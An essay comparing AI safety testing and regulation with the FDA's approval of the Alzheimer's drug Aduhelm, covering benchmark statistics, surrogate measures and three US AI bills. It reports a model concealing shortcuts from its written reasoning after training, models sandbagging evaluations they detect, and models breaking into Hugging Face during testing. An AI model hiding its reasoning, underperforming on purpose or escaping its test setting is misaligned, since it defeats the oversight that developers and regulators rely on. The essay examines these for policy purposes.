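A test result can be precise without being valid. Suppose a model handles 520 dangerous requests, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^520, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.57%. So a regulator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about one request in 174.

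This calculation comes from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. (Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws.) Kaur's position is that benchmarks are informative, but about a limited set of claims that one can compute in advance. Whether a clean result means much depends on how common the failure would be in an unsafe model:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 requests show no failure | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
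|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Existing benchmarks are therefore good enough for common failures, and Kaur is right to defend them against critics who call them nearly worthless. Part of the defence is odd, though, because it compares a strong sign of safety with a slightly weaker one. Kaur reports that, for judging whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, seeing no failures in 520 requests provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing one. But a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 requests, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate.

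The numbers become unmanageable for rare failures, and the table is still optimistic. Benchmarks often include many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the rest. If the requests come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 of them carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. The testers' computing budget also matters. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears.

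The bound of 0.57% holds only for requests like the ones in the test, and real users may send others. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark requests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Most real users are not attackers, so this does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent attacks. But without an assumption linking the test to actual use, a clean result puts no limit on failures after release, because a model could refuse every request in the test and still comply whenever someone asks in another language.

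People lost confidence in Aduhelm because it was unclear whether removing plaque slowed cognitive decline. It is also unclear whether AI safety test results predict harm, and testing a model on more requests cannot settle that. The FDA knew precisely how much plaque aducanumab removed, but it would have learned nothing more about memory from a larger scan study.

Kaur's most useful suggestion is to ask how well a test separates safe models from dangerous ones instead of counting requests. If an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure raises the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds would not help a regulator distinguish them. To measure an attack's success rate against dangerous models, testers must try it on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely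 build such reference models but almost never report how the attacks perform on them.

### Training against the test

AI developers train and select models partly on test scores, and this can make the scores less predictive of the behaviour they are supposed to reflect. Plaque does not respond to being measured, since an antibody can't detect a PET scan and clear only the areas the scanner covers.

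AI models often reason in writing before they answer, and people can read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By Google's figures, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though at least part of it came from the model concealing its shortcuts.

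The arrhythmia drugs in the CAST trial also improved a marker while patients did worse, but those drugs did not adapt to the marker. AI training repeatedly adjusts a model toward whatever earns a better score, and a model that hides a shortcut scores the same as one that doesn't take it. Drug companies also optimise, by picking the antibodies and doses that clear the most plaque, but they get only a handful of attempts over a decade.

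Choosing which version to release by its score can invalidate a test, even if the model conceals nothing. A model with a true failure rate of 0.6%, slightly worse than the bound above, has about a 4% chance of handling 520 requests without a failure. If a developer tests twenty equally unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one has no failures is 59%. The developer can release that version with a perfect score, but the 95% confidence no longer holds. A regulator could guard against this by keeping its test requests secret and limiting the number of attempts.

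A model that recognises the test would be harder to guard against. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and that a tester who measures an attack's success on a cooperative reference model will then overrate the attack.

### Trials that measured the outcome

The remedy in medicine is a randomised trial of the real outcome, and a few researchers have run such trials on AI. The clearest is a health care trial by Bean and colleagues, which Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. People used AI models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Given the full case in a single prompt, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the models in conversation named it 34% of the time, no better than people without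 AI.

Raman and colleagues broke the 61-point drop into steps. Replacing the doctors' prompts with prompts that patients wrote lowered the score by 12 points, and moving from a single prompt to a conversation lowered it by another 19. Better benchmarks could reproduce both conditions. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what people do with the answers, which no test of the model alone can capture. The size of each step depends on their order, and a single trial may not generalise, as they acknowledge. But the benchmark predicted benefit less well here than plaque removal did for gantenerumab. The drug delivered perhaps half the benefit its plaque removal predicted, whereas the near-perfect benchmark score came with no measurable benefit.

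Another trial they describe, by Abaluck and colleagues, gave AI assistance to health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions and rated the AI-assisted notes more favourably, but they got no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

Both trials measured whether AI helps, but a regulator mainly wants to know whether it harms. The closest design to a test of harm is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some novices access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with a task such as a laboratory procedure. This measures how people perform with the model, which benchmarks leave out. It is still a surrogate, because researchers will not let participants complete a weapon. Whether or not the trial finds uplift, its result applies only to the models tested, which developers may have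 replaced by the time it is published.

### How drug regulators came to trust surrogates

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compare drug and AI regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs partly because regulators know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have measured liver damage for decades, know how it progresses and can estimate its probability from large samples.

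AI offers much less of this. Regulators can name some harms but cannot put a probability on them, and there may be others they have not imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They think perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI is that AI evaluation fits poorly with the "large samples and well-defined risks" of drug approval.

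A developer can put 100,000 questions to a model far more cheaply than Biogen could recruit 3,000 patients, so AI testers have plenty of test results. But validating a surrogate requires comparing those results with outcomes, and the testers lack outcome data.

Carpenter and Ezell do not treat the obstacle as permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. With the experience that followed, they learned to accept surrogate endpoints such as tumour growth or blood sugar in place of death and illness, though the merits of doing so are still disputed. On this view, AI regulators might develop their own surrogates by collecting incident reports and checking them against earlier test scores. But Carpenter and Ezell also point out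 that regulators can learn this way only after harms occur, and the worst harms may leave conditions that are hard to escape.

The analogy with Aduhelm is also limited, because amyloid stood in for a benefit, whereas AI proxies mostly stand in for the absence of harm. If Biogen had measured plaque carelessly, it would probably have blurred the drug's effect and hurt its own application. But a developer that tests carelessly for dangerous behaviour will find less of it, and its model will look safer. Kaur's reference model matters so much because it shows whether the test could have found the danger if it had been there.

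The search for side effects in the Aduhelm trials is therefore the closer parallel to an AI safety test. Brain swelling was so common on the high dose that researchers could hardly have missed it. But even if all 3,285 participants had taken the drug, a side effect that struck one patient in 100,000 would have had about a 3% chance of appearing at all.

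## What did the approval cost the FDA, and what would protect an AI regulator?

By approving Aduhelm, the FDA lost a good deal of trust among the hospitals and insurers that decide whether patients get a drug. They usually take an FDA approval as good evidence that a drug works, but this time many of them reviewed the evidence themselves and refused the drug. Congress then investigated how the agency had handled the application and found faults that would have mattered even if plaque were a perfect surrogate.

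### A year of working together

In June 2019, about three months after Biogen halted its trials, FDA officials and the company agreed to analyze the data together. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in the year starting July 2019. Nobody knows the full number because the FDA kept no clear record. At least 66 calls and email exchanges have no official write-up, and an FDA reviewer said Biogen had kept the records of the working group's meetings.

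The FDA replied that working closely with the company fit its public health mission, since this might have been the first drug to slow Alzheimer's disease. Its internal review, completed eight days before the approval, found that its contacts with Biogen before the company applied for approval were appropriate, though they "exceeded the norm in some respects". The review relied partly on Billy Dunn's view that EMERGE might be "a home run". But as the committees point out, the FDA agreed to the collaboration before anyone had done the analyses that could support that view.

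The internal review was harsher about how the FDA then briefed its advisory committee. The FDA normally gives the committee two separate documents, one from the company and one from its own reviewers. For Aduhelm, the agency and Biogen wrote a joint document, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. This made it hard for readers to tell the agency's arguments from the company's. In October 2020, FDA staff even asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it into the company's section.

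The agency's statisticians took part in the working group at first, but from about October 2019, after they had raised concerns about the analyses, they received no further invitations. They first saw the joint document two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had started drafting it. The internal review concluded that the document gave their view too little weight and was "not an appropriate approach in this instance".

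The document doesn't seem to have swayed the advisers, who heard the statistical objections at the meeting and voted against the drug. The FDA did more damage afterwards, when it changed the legal basis for approval without consulting them. Dunn had told the November meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", and in 2018 guidance the FDA had found no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The agency later told the House committees that it had relied on data from three antibodies, and some of those data weren't available in November. The new data were a good reason to reconsider the surrogate, and also to consult the advisers again. At the internal briefing on 26 April 2021, the director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, seeing too little evidence for any kind of approval.

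None of this proves a corrupt motive. The heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres, who worked outside Dunn's office, also backed the approval. Officials who spend a year helping a company make sense of a damaged data set can come to share its hopes without acting in bad faith. Money may add to the pressure. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that companies may gain leverage over the FDA because their fees pay for its reviews and it must regularly submit its budgets to them. The House findings don't establish that fees affected this decision, but they show that a company can gain a lot of influence through access alone.

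### The refusals

In the months after the approval, several major medical centres, some insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover Aduhelm. Biogen had forecast peak revenue of $18 billion a year from the drug, but took in $3 million in 2021. It halved the list price, from $56,000 a year to $28,200. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of its target patients, so little of the market was left.

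Medicare applied its policy to the whole class of amyloid antibodies. Lecanemab had succeeded in a large trial, but Medicare still wouldn't pay for its routine use until the FDA moved it from accelerated to full approval. The Aduhelm decision therefore made it harder for patients to get a better-tested drug.

AI Now calls doctors and insurers an important second line of defence when the regulator has not been rigorous enough, and suggests that AI needs something similar. Corporate customers, cloud providers and liability insurers could each refuse a model they distrusted. But the refusals of Aduhelm depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. The drug was expensive, so insurers had a strong reason to examine it, while many AI models are cheap or free. Insurers would also have lost their own money by paying for a useless drug, whereas a company that buys a capable model loses nothing when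 a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital.

Liability insurers are the most promising candidates because they would pay for harm to third parties, but only if the law made developers responsible for that harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that uses liability as the backstop for severe harms, and finds that the framework states this principle without turning it into a workable standard.

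### What changed at the FDA

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. The FDA explained the new procedures in draft guidance in December 2024. In January 2025 it proposed that a trial counts as "under way" if enrolment has begun, the completion date is realistic, and the company's plans make timely completion likely.

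With these powers, the FDA could have withheld approval of Aduhelm until ENVISION was enrolling patients. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services had shown in September 2022 that slow trials were a wider problem. Of 278 accelerated approvals, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

The new law did less about the initial decision to approve a drug. A surrogate still only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and the FDA still doesn't have to ask its advisers whether it is. The House committees recommended better records of contacts with companies and a protocol for joint briefing documents. The FDA's internal review had already proposed using such documents only when the agency's own reviewers agree, but in August 2022 the FDA was still carrying out the review's recommendations.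 In January 2025 the inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm. The inspector general also recommended better records of meetings and clear rules on when a council of senior officials must advise on an application.

A simpler rule would require the FDA to return to its advisers whenever it changes the basis for an approval. The agency showed in March 2023 that it could ask them directly about a surrogate measure. Biogen's drug tofersen, for a rare inherited form of motor neurone disease, had missed its main clinical goal but lowered neurofilament, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. The FDA asked the committee that had reviewed Aduhelm whether that drop was reasonably likely to predict benefit. All nine voting members said yes, though only three found the clinical evidence convincing. The FDA then approved the drug based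 on the drop in neurofilament, with a further trial already under way.

The FDA's record since then is mixed. In June 2023 it granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because the therapy made muscles produce a shortened version of a missing protein. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that October. In 2024 Peter Marks, the biologics chief who had supported Aduhelm's approval, overruled FDA reviewers and widened the therapy's use. The FDA narrowed the label in 2025 after two teenagers who had received the therapy died of liver failure. In this case, the agency discounted a disappointing result even though the confirmatory trial had been nearly finished at approval.

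### Three bills before Congress

American officials already decide in practice when some AI models are released. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Trump administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026. So the choice now is partly between informal approval and approval under published rules.

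*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals for such rules that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act dates from 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

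| | MONITOR | FRONTIER | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards, checked before internal or external use |

SAFE gives the developer the least control over the tests. FRONTIER gave it more, at least in the version Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In the Foundation for American Innovation's approving description of that version, a developer writes its own safety framework, a licensed organisation judges whether the framework is adequate, and an auditor the developer brings in certifies that the company follows it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that a new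 under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers. Without those safeguards, the company would draft the standard it has to meet, much as Biogen helped draft the document its judges read.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. The group also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, even though the market of private verifiers would take years to build. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill lets the government block models and leaves stronger state laws in place.

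Government testing also has a weakness, because evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to see its problems as their own, as some FDA officials perhaps did. The House findings suggest that the regulator should keep its own log of every substantive contact with the company, which would take little effort. They also suggest that whoever evaluates a model should write a separate report, and that the regulator should publish it, including any dissent, alongside its decision. The FDA did publish a memorandum recording its biostatistics director's objection to Aduhelm, but only when it approved the drug. Hashim and colleagues mention no comparable duty in any of the three bills.

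They don't mention an equivalent of the confirmatory trial either. SAFE would require companies to report incidents (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). FRONTIER's July version also provides for reports of incidents such as the theft of a model or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Such reports would be valuable, but they only capture failures that someone notices and discloses. An AI equivalent of ENVISION would have to check the predictions made from the tests, such as a low rate of successful misuse, against what people did with the model. A regulator could make the company begin that study before release, as the FDA now can with drugs.

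Withdrawal is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within hours. The SAFE sponsors propose emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues expect that power to start almost at once, although most of the act would take 18 months to come into force. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no order can recall the model because people will have copied them. Provisional approval therefore makes sense only for models that stay under someone's control. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of weights has to treat its first decision as final and ask for stronger evidence beforehand.

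AI companies also try to influence the rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make it legally harder than before to block a dangerous model. Such lobbying is normal, and companies know things about their models that legislators need to know. But it gives Congress a reason to write requirements for record-keeping and dissent into the law, so that an official friendly to the companies can't waive them.

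### Days to test, and evidence outsiders can't see

Outside testers currently work on terms that the AI companies set, whereas FDA officials did not need Biogen's goodwill to see its data. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed these limits to the voluntary arrangement with the companies, under which testers "have to stay on their good side".

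A legal right of access would fix only part of this, because testers also need staff and computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. A deadline makes the problem worse if the company may release its model once the deadline passes. It would be safer to let the regulator pause the deadline when a developer provides access late, so that the delay postpones the developer's release instead of shortening the tests.

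Testing just before release may also be too late. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Drug regulators can rely on approval before sale because an unsold drug harms few people outside its trials. SAFE's checks before internal use come closer to addressing Hobbhahn's concern, though they would still miss harm during training.

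Giving testers good access doesn't let the public check the result, and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish because it could help an attacker. Critics of Aduhelm could make their case because they had the trial results and the statistical objections. If AI evidence has to stay secret, a regulator could show all of it to a standing panel of outside experts under confidentiality rules and publish the panel's votes and reasons. The panel would need to see the evidence behind the final decision as well as the initial case, which the FDA failed to ensure with Aduhelm.

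### The case for a looser gate

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew almost the opposite lesson in *Adumbrations of Aducanumab* (2021). He also thought the evidence for the drug was poor, but he believed the FDA usually does harm by being too slow and strict, and he worried that the scandal would make it stricter still. In his view, much of the trouble comes from tying the decision about whether patients may take a drug to the decision about whether insurers have to pay for it.

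Later events partly support Alexander. From April 2022, Medicare mostly wouldn't pay for Aduhelm, though the drug was still legal. That was close to separating the two decisions, and very few patients took the drug. But the hospitals and insurers that refused it were relying on two large trials that Biogen had run to win FDA approval. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski for the general point that the public knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Looser approval requirements might leave buyers free to decide but with much less evidence. Buyers can also only protect themselves, which does little for the bystanders whom a dangerous AI model might hurt.

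The harm from delay is a stronger argument against requiring approval before AI models are released. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, warn that an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to technological stagnation. For patients with no other treatment, delaying a good drug by a year can mean a year of avoidable decline. People waiting for a new AI model can usually use the previous one, so during a short review they go without only the improvement. That improvement could still be large if the new model finds security flaws that defenders urgently need to fix, though giving those defenders early access would reduce the loss. Nobody has good estimates of how much harm delay would do in AI, but a long queue at an understaffed agency would certainly increase it.

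Pre-approval can also protect large firms from competition, and AI Now concedes that FDA requirements have done so in the drug industry. The bills limit this effect by focusing on the most advanced developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that with so few, government assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If taxpayers funded the assessments, a new company could enter the market without paying for its own auditors, and the regulator wouldn't depend on fees from the firms it judges. The obvious federal body to do this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts its current budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models systematically. By comparison, Biogen expected to spend at least $500 million on a sales force for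 Aduhelm.
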